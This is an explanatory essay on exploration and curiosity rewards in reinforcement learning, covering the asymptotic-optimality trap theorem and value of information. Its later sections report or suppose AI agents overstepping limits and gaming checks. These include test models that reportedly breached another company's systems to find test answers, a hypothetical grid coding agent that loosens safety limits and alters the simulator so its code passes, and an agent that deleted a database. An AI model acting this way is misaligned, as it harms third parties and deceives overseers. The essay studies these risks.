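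Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison in *Information is Power*. They trained agents, without any task reward, in three simulated worlds where things moved about, often out of view. In the first, the agent could permanently stop drifting particles by tagging them. In the second, it could freeze a bouncing box or pin it in place. In the third, an arena from the video game *Doom*, monsters approached and the agent could turn left, turn right or shoot.

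The agent rewarded for information gain sought out the moving things, watched them and mostly left them alone. In the arena it turned until a monster was close and then kept the monster in the middle of its view. Rhinehart and colleagues' main method, IC2, rewards an agent for keeping its beliefs close to those it has held earlier in the episode. An agent trained this way stopped the particles, froze the box and shot the monsters. SMiRL's reward, applied to what the agent could see, tended to produce agents that hid from the moving objects. An agent rewarded for both familiar beliefs and information tended to trap the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. The researchers suspect that the remaining movement earned the agent some reward for information.

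These are small simulations, with three training runs per method, and the results depend on the tools the agents had. Shooting was the only way to stop a monster in the arena, while in the other worlds the agent could stop things without destroying them. The reward gave the agent a reason to end the movement, and the set-up determined whether it did so by tagging or killing. Rhinehart and colleagues still warn that such agents, if deployed without safeguards among living things, may learn to trap or destroy them unless cooperation looks like a better way to avoid future uncertainty. Several such robots in one place would probably learn to disable each other.

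Information gain wasn't destructive in these worlds because the moving objects kept providing new information. An agent with that reward can still do damage when too little is happening. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that it may set off chaotic events it only partly understands, since it can gain more information that way than by standing still. For example, this agent would switch on the coin machine if it were off.

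### Making a mess and tidying it away

Rewards for surprise often favour disorder. Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with two novelty-seeking methods, Pathak's prediction-error method and random network distillation. In *Tetris*, where a player must clear falling blocks before they reach the top, SMiRL learned to play almost perfectly without seeing a score. The novelty-seeking agents built more and more varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse. In another test, a simulated humanoid started out sliding towards a cliff. It learned to brace itself at the edge under SMiRL and to jump off under the novelty-seeking methods. On a treadmill, the novelty-seeking agents rolled around, and Berseth and colleagues describe them as maximising the variety and number of falls.

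Rewarding an agent for surprise can also protect an object, if the object is less predictable intact than broken. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) built a grid in which an agent can catch butterflies that fly about at random. An agent rewarded for surprise learned to avoid catching them, because a grid with live butterflies takes on more arrangements. An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise chased and caught them. In a maze where nothing moved by itself, the surprise-seeking agent found the exit, while the surprise-avoiding agent stood still, a failure researchers call the dark-room problem.

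Rewarding an agent for predictability can be harmless. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added SMiRL's reward, with a weight of about 0.12, to an agent's ordinary reward in a simulation of energy use, and consumption became steadier. Such a reward becomes a problem when the unpredictable thing is one that people want to keep.

Several researchers have tried to combine the benefits of seeking surprise and avoiding it. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) has two policies take turns controlling one agent, one seeking novelty and the other returning to predictable states. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a single network for both aims. Hugessen and colleagues' agent tries both and favours the one that moves the entropy of its surroundings further from what a random agent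 would produce. Whether it catches butterflies or avoids them therefore depends on which is easier.

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, combine the two in one formula:

reward = information gain − λ × (expected entropy of the next state),

where λ is a weight. While the agent is still learning how its environment works, the information term can outweigh the penalty. Once it has learned, only the penalty remains, and the agent prefers whatever makes the next state more predictable. They designed this so that a single agent could cope with both the butterflies and the maze. For the thing under study, though, it's an unfortunate sequence. The agent would have a reason to watch a butterfly until it understood how butterflies fly, and then a reason to catch it.

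### Learning by knocking things down

Researchers have sometimes deliberately built destructive probes into an experiment. In *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Denil, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave agents a tower of five blocks and asked how many separate pieces it contained. Some blocks were stuck together, in a different way each time, but the towers all looked the same, so the agent had to push the tower over and watch how it fell. In one version it pushed individual blocks, and in another it swung a large ball called the fist.

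The agents learned to answer almost perfectly with either tool. They were much more accurate, and usually faster, than when random pushes replaced their own. One agent, trained to act every tenth of a second, still waited about the same real time when the researchers let it act more often. It had learned to wait until it could see the answer, rather than for a fixed number of moves.

The experimenters' set-up caused this damage. The agents got no reward for information, only for a right answer, with a penalty for a wrong or late one. The discount on later rewards made them hurry. The task gave no value to a standing tower, and a new one appeared in every episode. In another task in the same paper, agents with the same kind of reward found the heaviest of four blocks by poking them. The blocks could only move up and down, and nothing broke. When one block was usually much heavier than the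 rest, the agents tended to answer as soon as they found a heavy one. When the weights were closer, they usually poked all four first.

The same collapse can be a failure in a different task. In *Learning Manipulation under Physics Constraints with Visual Perception* (2019), an agent with no prior knowledge of physics had to copy a target structure out of blocks, placing each one without bringing down what it had already built.

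In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately crashed a small physical drone to teach it to fly indoors using one camera. Human pilots steer clear of obstacles when they can, so recordings of good flying contain almost no examples of what to avoid. The researchers therefore had the drone repeatedly pick a random direction, fly straight until it hit something, and return to its starting point. It crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments, over 40 hours of flight.

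A neural network then learned to tell images taken shortly before a crash from images taken well before one. To steer, the drone ran the network on the left, the right and the whole of its camera image, and turned towards the side that looked safer. In a bare hallway it flew an average of 115 metres before hitting anything, compared with 96 for people steering by the same camera image. Beside a glass door it averaged 28 metres, compared with 84 for people. A method that estimated distances from the image, and had trouble with glass, averaged only 3. People did better than the drone in four of the six test environments, and the drone had trained in two of the six.

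Gandhi and colleagues programmed the crashes rather than using a curiosity reward, and they had decided beforehand that they could lose the drone's protective hull, which was cheap and easy to replace. They only had to consider the hull because a small drone crashing indoors does little other damage. Later researchers kept the idea that collisions are worth learning from. *Collision Replay* (2021) trained a model to estimate how many steps away a collision was, and did slightly better than its own version of the 2017 method at telling near from far. *FPV-CRASH* (2026), a dataset for finding the moment of a crash in drone videos, cites the original experiment.

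### Playing near deadly objects

Burda and colleagues used random network distillation, a curiosity reward, to train agents to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, though nobody had programmed it to. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in the jungle game *Pitfall!*. Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that dangerous situations still look new to the agent because they are hard to reach and survive, so it has seen few of them. In a recording of one episode, the curiosity reward also rose sharply at several moments when the agent lost a life.

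The objective and the set-up both contributed. The reward made danger attractive because danger was rare. The researchers had also chosen to let the curiosity reward continue past "game over", so dying didn't cut off the agent's expected future reward. They defend this choice with the example of a player attempting a tricky move to reach a secret room. If she fails, she only has to replay the boring early part, and treating failure as the end of all reward would make her too cautious. Agents trained this way found more rooms than agents whose curiosity reward stopped at game over.

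An earlier study by some of the same researchers shows how the choice could also keep an agent alive. Burda et al. rewarded agents only for prediction error and removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so death became an ordinary event, "to be avoided only if it is boring". The agents avoided it because dying sent them back to the start, which they could already predict. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, a half-broken wall makes a more complicated pattern than a full one. Losing the last life restores the full wall, so the agent kept the ball in play.

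The same reward led the agent to break the bricks and preserve itself, and both behaviours depended on what the game did next. If each death had led to an unfamiliar level, that reward would have favoured dying. A physical robot doesn't restart after it is destroyed. It would need to expect its observations to end at that point, but an agent trained in a world that always restarts has had no chance to learn this.

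## Must an agent that explores everything end in a trap?

An agent can explore dangerously without a curiosity reward. The theorem mentioned earlier, that sufficiently thorough explorers end up destroyed or incapacitated, applies even to an agent rewarded only for its task, if its designers require it to eventually perform as well as possible in whatever world it is in. The theorem first appeared in Cohen and Hutter's *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). Elliot Catt joined them for the revised version, which added "or Incapacitated" to the title.

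### Optimal from here on

In this theory every reward lies between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy π at step t is the average reward the agent can expect from then on, with nearer steps usually counting for more:

V(π, t) = (1/Γₜ) E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …].

Here γₖ is the weight on step k and Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t onwards. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. Without this division, every value would shrink towards zero, and every policy would eventually look optimal. V*(t) is the value of the best policy from the same point.

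Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

V*(t) − V(π, t) → 0 with probability 1.

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if that gap, averaged over the agent's life so far, goes to zero with probability 1. An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities, which includes worlds where the laws of physics change on a particular date.

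*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that separates the weak standard from the strong one. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent meets the weak standard because the bad pulls become a vanishing share of all its pulls, but it fails the strong one because each bad pull loses as much reward as the one before.

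Both standards measure the agent against the best it could do from its current state, not from where it started. In a trap where every action is equally bad, every action is also optimal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) objects that this counts an agent stuck in Hell as a success. These are weak standards, so it is surprising that meeting them should be fatal.

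### One more try

The theorem assumes that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the true environment, which Cohen and Hutter call the *No Heaven Assumption*. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time forever. If it did, it could safely stop exploring and keep doing what it was doing.

A strongly optimal agent that can always press a certain button cannot stop for good after seven presses, even if none of them helped. Suppose a second world behaves exactly like the real one until the eighth press, and then gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If the agent never presses again, it sees the same history in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world it could always get a value of 1 by pressing the button, but by the No Heaven Assumption its actual value stays below 1 by a margin that never shrinks to zero. The second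 world is computable, so this lasting gap means the agent is not strongly optimal.

It must therefore press an eighth time, and by the same argument a ninth and a tenth. Cohen and Hutter extend this argument from a single press to computable plans of any length. Their *Try Everything Lemma* states that if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent carries out every such plan from it infinitely often. The agent presses even if it considers the second world extremely unlikely, because its designers required it to succeed in *every* computable environment, including that one.

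The rest of the proof is short. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan again and again. The probability that the event still hasn't happened after N separate attempts is at most

(1 − ε)ᴺ.

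If an event has a 1% chance (ε) of happening on each attempt, the chance that it still hasn't happened is 37% after 100 attempts, 0.7% after 500 and 0.004% after 1,000, and it goes to zero as the attempts continue. So every event either happens or *becomes inaccessible*, meaning that there is no such recurring opportunity for it to happen.

For a weakly optimal agent, the result is slightly weaker, covering only opportunities that take up a lasting share of the agent's time. If the chance to press came only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent could decline it every time, because its average loss would approach zero.

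The title comes from treating the agent's destruction as the event. Cohen and Hutter's proof is the same whether destruction means that all later rewards are zero, that later observations no longer depend on what the agent does, or that a person shown the agent's history says the agent looks destroyed.

The proof also covers events that don't happen to the agent, such as the burning of the only copy of a manuscript. If the agent always has the manuscript and a lit candle within reach, it will eventually burn the manuscript, even if it expects to learn nothing from doing so. The alternative is that the burning becomes inaccessible. This is bad if it happens because the agent is incapacitated, but the manuscript's owner can also bring it about by locking the manuscript in a vault. The vault must be able to keep the agent out, because opening it is also an event, which the agent will eventually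 cause if it always can.

### Three agents that explore enough

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent can meet the strong standard, but their proof covers only deterministic agents. An agent that randomises can explore with probability 1/t at step t. That probability falls towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent will always explore again.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* used this freedom to build the first agent that meets the strong standard. It is called Inq, for "inquisitive reinforcement learner". Inq usually does what it expects to bring the most reward. It also considers *expeditions* of every length m, each planned to gain as much information as possible, and takes the next step of an expedition with probability

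min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain},

where η is a constant. It includes expeditions it could have begun up to m − 1 steps ago, so that it has some chance of finishing each one. There are thus up to m expeditions of length m to choose from at any moment, and the caps on their probabilities add up to at most 1. Because Inq's starting beliefs have finite entropy, its exploration fades as it runs out of things to learn. The proof also requires that Inq doesn't become ever more far-sighted as it ages.

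BayesExp, an earlier agent, sets aside whole phases for maximising information gain. It meets the weak standard if its planning horizon grows more slowly than its age.

An agent that uses Thompson sampling is driven more by reward. It draws one environment at random from its beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for about as long as it plans ahead, and then draws again. It may never learn what happens under policies that aren't optimal in any environment it considers plausible. Leike and colleagues proved that its expected gap from the optimum goes to zero, but left open whether it is also weakly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter have since described it as weakly optimal.

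According to Cohen and Hutter, all three agents try everything even when the No Heaven Assumption is false, and therefore get themselves destroyed or incapacitated. In the paper's small gridworld with traps, the three agents explored until they fell into one, while an agent that left exploration to a mentor did not.

### An agent that gives up

AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, also considers every computable environment, but it weighs each by its probability and maximises expected reward, so it can stop exploring. Cohen and Hutter show this with a miniature version that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i, which makes 1/4 for step 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

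Always playing safe is worth 0.5. Trying the other action once at the start is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5875.

With probability 1/4 the agent finds maximal reward and keeps it. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and goes back to the safe action. So it should explore at least once.

Now suppose it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing. That rules out every starting step up to 100 and raises the probability that the action never pays to 102/103. One more try is then worth at most

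(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5, and the agent never tries again. By the same arithmetic, a failure at step 9 would have been enough to stop it.

This caution can hurt an unlucky agent. If the action starts yielding rewards at step 200, an agent that gave up on it at step 100 will forever receive half the reward it could have had. A strongly optimal agent would find the better action because it never gives up on any action. Cohen and Hutter think AIXI's behaviour is reasonable in light of their theorem. Nothing in this toy example can destroy the agent, and a risk of destruction would normally give it more reason to stop.

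Leike and colleagues compare the two attitudes on a row of levers. The first lever gives a reward of 1 − δ, one of the n others gives 1, and the rest give 0. For a range of small δ, the Bayes-optimal agent keeps pulling the first lever, while Thompson sampling tries n/2 of the others on average before it finds the best one. With 1,000 other levers, δ at 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent gives up 10 units of reward and Thompson sampling about 500.

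How much a Bayesian agent explores depends heavily on its prior, though. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter constructed a *dogmatic prior* under which AIXI may never take a single exploratory action. The prior gives great weight to a world in which any departure from some chosen policy brings zero reward for ever. As long as that policy keeps producing some reward, AIXI sticks to it, however poor it is. This reverses the proof above, because the agent never presses the button if it cannot rule out a Hell behind it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding good exploration to AIXI, such as Thompson sampling, to restore its eventual optimality, but in a world with traps this would also restore the danger of falling into one.

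### How much the theorem proves

The theorem concerns the limit, so it doesn't show how long the agent will last. Suppose an agent tries a dangerous action with probability 1/t at step t, and each try has a 1% chance of destroying it. The agent is certain to be destroyed eventually, but the probability that it has been destroyed is only about 13% after a million steps and 19% after a billion, and doesn't reach one half until around step 7 × 10²⁹. An engineer could accept that risk. The agents in the gridworld fell into traps much sooner, but each square there had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap. Leike and colleagues think a concrete rate of convergence is probably impossible in so general a setting, so a general forecast of when an agent will be destroyed may be impossible too.

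"Incapacitated" also covers more than it seems to. The theorem counts an agent as incapacitated unless it has a recurring opportunity to be destroyed, with a fixed minimum chance of success each time. Suppose the agent's surroundings keep getting safer, so that its chance of being destroyed is 1% at the first opportunity, 0.5% at the second, 0.25% at the third and so on. It has about a 98% chance of surviving them all. If it has no more reliable way of being destroyed, it counts as incapacitated, though it may be in perfect working order. So does an agent whose owners have made it indestructible. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the agent will almost certainly be destroyed, as one online commenter concluded because an agent that physically cannot be destroyed seemed so unlikely. The revised paper concedes that destruction could become inaccessible for esoteric reasons that don't amount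 to real incapacitation.

Cohen announced the paper in a forum post, also titled *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, and readers questioned how widely the paper's result applies. One pointed out that the agent must be ready for universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know this won't happen, the reader argued, and can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that people are only pretty sure it won't happen, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction.

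The reader is right about the theorem. Its proof depends on worlds that suddenly turn into Heaven after the nth press of a button, and the proof fails for an agent that may ignore such worlds. Cohen's reply describes a real trade-off, but the theorem doesn't establish it. Still, less exotic worlds can also keep an agent exploring. Leike and colleagues describe a simple environment with a side path that is closed now but may open at some unknown step and lead to higher reward. Closed paths do sometimes open, and an agent that must succeed whenever this one does has to keep checking it forever. If each check carried a small fixed risk of death, the agent would eventually die.

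Another reader asked why the paper ends by calling for more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents instead of recommending Bayesian optimality. Cohen answered that the simplest version of parenting includes a Bayes-optimal agent. Almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior, so requiring Bayesian optimality hardly limits how much an agent explores. A Bayes-optimal agent would probably strike a better balance between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily the right balance.

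A third objection was that some exploration is plainly safe. A person trying a new dish doesn't know whether they will like it but is confident that it won't poison them. An agent with a good model of its world could look for places where it is unsure of the reward but sure that nothing permanent will go wrong. This is consistent with the theorem, because an agent that explored only in this way would never touch the button if it thought the button might kill it, and so would not be asymptotically optimal. Its safety would depend on its confidence being justified, which is hardest to ensure in unfamiliar places. Cohen took a blunter view in the post, arguing that exploration isn't safe and that an agent should leave it to a person or some other trusted party.

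Someone also asked for a weaker guarantee that would still be useful in proofs, and Cohen had no good answer beyond matching a mentor's performance. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike had judged asymptotic optimality to be the only objective and non-trivial standard for general environments. If he was right, the theorem counts against the only such standard the field had.

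### Theory without traps

Theoretical work that assumes an ergodic environment usually measures success by *regret*, the total reward an agent gives up compared with following the best policy from the beginning. A good learner has sublinear regret, meaning its average loss per step approaches zero.

No learner can guarantee sublinear regret in an environment with traps. Plaut and colleagues call the simplest case the Heaven or Hell problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot know in advance which is which. Because it may pick wrongly and cannot go back, its expected loss grows at every later step. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming *recoverability*. If an agent behaves as badly as possible for a while and then switches to the best policy, the lasting loss from its bad start must shrink to zero as the switch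 comes later. Under that assumption, and some conditions on the discounting, any agent whose expected gap from the best policy goes to zero also has sublinear regret.

These results are correct, and they apply to games and simulators that restart. But engineers go wrong when they treat the absence of traps as a harmless simplification. Cohen and Hutter contrast it with the common assumption that noise is Gaussian. An algorithm that assumes Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the real noise isn't quite Gaussian, whereas one designed for an ergodic world may fail catastrophically in a real one. Agents with sublinear regret in ergodic environments were already well known to fall into traps when there are any. The theorem extends this warning to agents that are guaranteed only to do as well as possible from wherever they end up.

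One response is to let the agent learn in an environment where it can recover from its mistakes, as the theory assumes. Cohen and Hutter observe that parents keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic in this way, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. Plaut and colleagues classify the other solutions by what they assume. Some assume that the designers give the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, and others that someone who already knows the dangers can help it. Without either, an agent choosing between two unmarked doors can only guess which one is safe.

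## What is knowledge worth to an agent with other goals?

An agent that must succeed in every possible world never has enough information. If it instead wants information for some other purpose, it can decide how much each answer is worth to that purpose and refuse to sacrifice more than that to get it.

The decision analyst Ronald Howard worked out how to set that price in 1966. He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown fact before a decision, and asked how much the decision-maker should pay. The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do at its goal by deciding after an observation instead of before it:

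VOI = Σ P(e) maxₐ E[U(a) | e] − maxₐ E[U(a)].

Here e runs over the possible results of the observation, and U(a) measures how well action a serves the agent's goal. In the first term, the agent picks the best action for each result and averages over the results. In the second, it picks one action without observing. The observation is worth making if its VOI is greater than the utility the agent loses by making it.

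The camper in the earlier example has a single match, equally likely to be good or a dud, and can stay or walk back for more. Staying is worth 10 if the match lights and 0 if it doesn't. Walking back guarantees a fire but takes up the evening, so it is worth 6. Without more information, staying is worth 5 on average, so the camper should walk.

The camper now has the moisture meter that is right 90% of the time. If it reads "good", staying is worth 9. If it reads "dud", walking is still worth 6. The two readings are equally likely, so the camper gets 7.5 on average, and the reading is worth 7.5 − 6 = 1.5. Knowing for certain whether the match is good would raise the average to 8, so no test of the match can be worth more than 2.

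If the walk is short and worth 9.5, the camper should walk whatever the meter reads, so the reading is worth nothing even though it still carries 0.53 bits of information. If the camper has a second meter with independent errors and both read "good", the match is good with probability 98.8%, and staying is worth 9.88, more than the walk. The two readings together are worth about 0.16, although neither is worth anything alone.

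### Information that cannot change the decision

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to agents that rely on stored memories. In its example, an agent remembers a delivery address it saved sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably send routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, even though it is equally unsure of the address in both cases.

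They give a short proof that an observation cannot reduce the expected loss of an action the agent is going to take anyway. Let b(z) be the agent's probability that the world is in state z, and L(a, z) the loss from action a in that state. The expected loss after a check, averaged over its possible results o, is

Σₒ P(o) Σ_z b(z | o) L(a, z) = Σ_z b(z) L(a, z) Σₒ P(o | z) = Σ_z b(z) L(a, z).

The first step uses Bayes' rule, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities of all the results sum to 1. This leaves the expected loss before the check. Reassuring and alarming results therefore cancel exactly, if the check doesn't change the world. An agent that scored checks by how much safer they made its current plan would never check anything. A check is useful only if the agent would act differently after at least one of its results.

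In the table's example, the address is wrong with probability 0.2, and a check is right 90% of the time. The agent loses 0.05 by checking and 1 by declining to send the parcel.

| Loss if the address is wrong | Best choice without a check | Information gain from a check | Value of the check | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send | 0.36 bits | 0 | Send unchecked |
| 4 | Send | 0.36 bits | 0.46 | Check first |
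| 10 | Decline | 0.36 bits | 0.54 | Check first |
| 40 | Decline | 0.36 bits | 0 | Decline unchecked |

The information gain is the same in every row because it depends only on the agent's beliefs and the reliability of the check. In the last row, even after a check confirms the address, there is a 2.7% chance that it is wrong. The expected loss from sending is therefore 1.08, which is more than the loss from declining. Wang and colleagues prove that if a check is imperfect, the agent should decline without checking once the stakes are high enough. A perfect check can stay worthwhile at any stakes if the loss from running it is small enough.

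They also built a program that decides which memories an agent should verify. In one test they changed only the size of the possible loss, with 500 cases at each of three levels. The program verified memories in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. At the high level it never let a harmful action through, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let one through in 64.2% of cases.

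Another test showed the problem with the two meters. The program approved 17% of the safe actions when it considered only one check at a time, and all of them when it could also consider pairs of checks. It approved no harmful actions in either case. These results come from simulated tasks and cover only harms that the simulator scores. In a second environment, with only part of the system transferred, harmful actions still got through in 7.9% of cases.

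### When free information cannot hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. If a horse's chance of winning is one number given a little evidence and another given a lot, and both calculations are correct, why should a gambler prefer the second?

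Good answered by comparing an agent that decides now with one that looks first. For each action a and each possible result e of looking, let f(a, e) be the probability of e multiplied by the expected utility of a given e. An agent that decides now must choose one action for all results, so its expected utility is the maximum over actions of Σₑ f(a, e). An agent that looks first can choose the best action for each result, so its expected utility is the sum over results of the maximum of f(a, e) over actions. The second quantity can't be smaller, because the agent could still choose the same action for every result. It is larger unless some single action is among the best for every result.

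The camper's numbers, with the walk worth 6 again, show how this works.

| Action | Part from "good" readings | Part from "dud" readings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Walk | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Best for each reading | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. If a government replaces one national tax regime with the best available regime for each state, total income can't fall. Before Good, Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in an unpublished note in the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954.

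The theorem is about what the agent expects before it looks. A particular observation can still mislead it, and the guarantee has conditions.

The observation must cost nothing, which Ahmed and Salow take to exclude costs in time and lost opportunities as well as money. Wheeler reports in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that Bayesians commonly attribute apparent exceptions to the theorem to hidden costs of learning.

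The observation must also leave the facts that matter to the decision unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this in *The Value of Knowledge* with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed. When it is, he says he is sure the match is dry because he lit it earlier. His test correctly showed that the match was dry, but it also used up the match. The next section works out how such lasting damage changes the value of a probe.

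An observation can break this condition without damaging anything. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* points out that competitors may change their behaviour in response to an experiment. A company that drills a test well, for example, may alert a rival and drive up the price of neighbouring land.

Finally, the agent must expect to update its beliefs correctly on the information and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who has good reason not to look, because he knows that a worm in his brain will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. Skyrms also notes that the proof uses Savage's decision theory. The theorem can fail for an agent that treats its own choice as evidence about facts the choice cannot influence.

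Ahmed and Salow offer a less fanciful case. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points in one of 60 directions numbered 0 to 59, and an observer can read it only to within one step. If the hand points to 52, a glance leaves 51, 52 and 53 as possibilities. Two of the three are odd, so the observer pays 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the number is odd, and loses because 52 is even. If the hand points to an odd number, the observer bets on even at the same price and also loses. The observer can therefore foresee that looking at the clock, though free, will lead to a 60-cent loss.

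This conclusion is disputed, because an observer who knew exactly which three positions the glance had left open could work out that the hand was on the middle one. But the example still shows that an agent may need to know what it has learned before it can count on free information to help.

### Does almost every goal call for knowledge?

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that capable agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. Knowledge seems to be one of them. Whatever an agent's goal, some actions will serve it better than others, and the agent is rarely sure which. By Good's theorem, the agent expects to do better if it gets free information that might change its choice. So almost any goal gives an agent a reason to learn, even if nobody rewarded it for curiosity.

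In a few cases, knowledge is worth nothing to an agent. If an agent's goal is to press one key every minute, and nothing can stop it, no fact about the world could change what it should do. If something could stop it, the agent would have a reason to find out what.

More importantly, the argument doesn't give an agent a reason to learn everything. For the camper to whom walking is worth 6, the first meter reading is worth 1.5. If it reads "good", a second meter is worth 0.18, because the camper would go back for more matches if the second read "dud". If the second also reads "good", a third meter alone is worth nothing, and a third and fourth together are worth about 0.02. The camper should stop there unless more readings take almost no effort. Once it knew all about the match, a curious agent would look for something else to study, while the camper would light the fire.

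This stopping point depends on the stakes. If every outcome mattered a hundred times as much to the camper and the meters cost the same, each reading would be worth a hundred times as much, and the third and fourth together would be worth 2. An agent with a very ambitious goal may therefore keep investigating for a long time, even if it values knowledge only as a means to that goal.

The agent also counts only the costs that its goal includes. Suppose an observation costs the agent c and harms other people by h, and the agent's goal gives that harm a weight w. The agent goes ahead if

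VOI > c + wh.

The agent described earlier looks for the cause of a slow website by switching off servers. If the diagnosis is worth 10 to the agent, the agent loses 1 by doing the work and customers lose 500, an agent with w = 0 goes ahead. Any weight above 0.018 would stop it, so even a crude concern for customers would be enough in this case. But the necessary weight rises with the value of the answer. If the diagnosis were worth 1,000, the agent would go ahead even if it counted the customers' losses in full.

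"Free" in Good's theorem means free to the agent. If an agent's goal ignores privacy, reading strangers' messages is free, and the theorem gives the agent no reason to hold back. In July 2026, models OpenAI was testing breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to look for solutions to the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) and a statement from OpenAI.

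Wang and colleagues note that the loss function in their method "encodes whose costs count and how much". They recommend documenting and auditing it when it is written by hand, because a mistake in it invisibly changes when the agent acts and when it declines.

### Ignorance as a limit on harm

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that an agent with the wrong objective needs knowledge of its environment to do extreme harm. They call a policy *uninformed* if it contains no information about either the environment or what the designer wants. An untrained neural network is the usual example. If it controlled a humanoid robot, the robot would probably fall over and lie there. But a superintelligent robot pursuing an equally random objective could rearrange the world to achieve it.

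They also describe a coding agent that works on the software for an energy grid. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A highly capable agent rewarded for reducing outages could loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passed the tests. The capable agent is more dangerous because it knows how the grid, the tests and the approval process work.

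The harmlessness of ignorance is a premise of their model, which they support with examples like these. What they prove is that, under their conditions, a designer must supply a very large amount of information to make an objective safe for a sufficiently capable agent. The minimum number of bits is

D / p,

where D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and p is the best average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The smaller p is, the more acceptable outcomes the designer must identify as alternatives in case the first choices turn out to be impossible.

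This bound depends on numbers that nobody knows. If D is 4 bits and p is one in a billion, the minimum is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets an agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. People's preferences are probably more regular than either version assumes, which would make a safe objective easier to specify.

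The premise about ignorance is more convincing for harms that require many correct steps than for those that require only one. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database knew how to issue the command but apparently had not checked what it would delete, and knowing that might have prevented the damage. If an agent has the wrong objective, however, a better understanding of the consequences may only help it pursue that objective.

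Marklund and colleagues discuss two common ways to limit such an agent. Engineers can keep its policy close to the one it started with, or stop its training early. Both can be seen as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some imperfect objective combined with a tight enough limit does better than ignorance, even if the designer can supply very little information. The proof doesn't show how to find that objective or where to set the limit.

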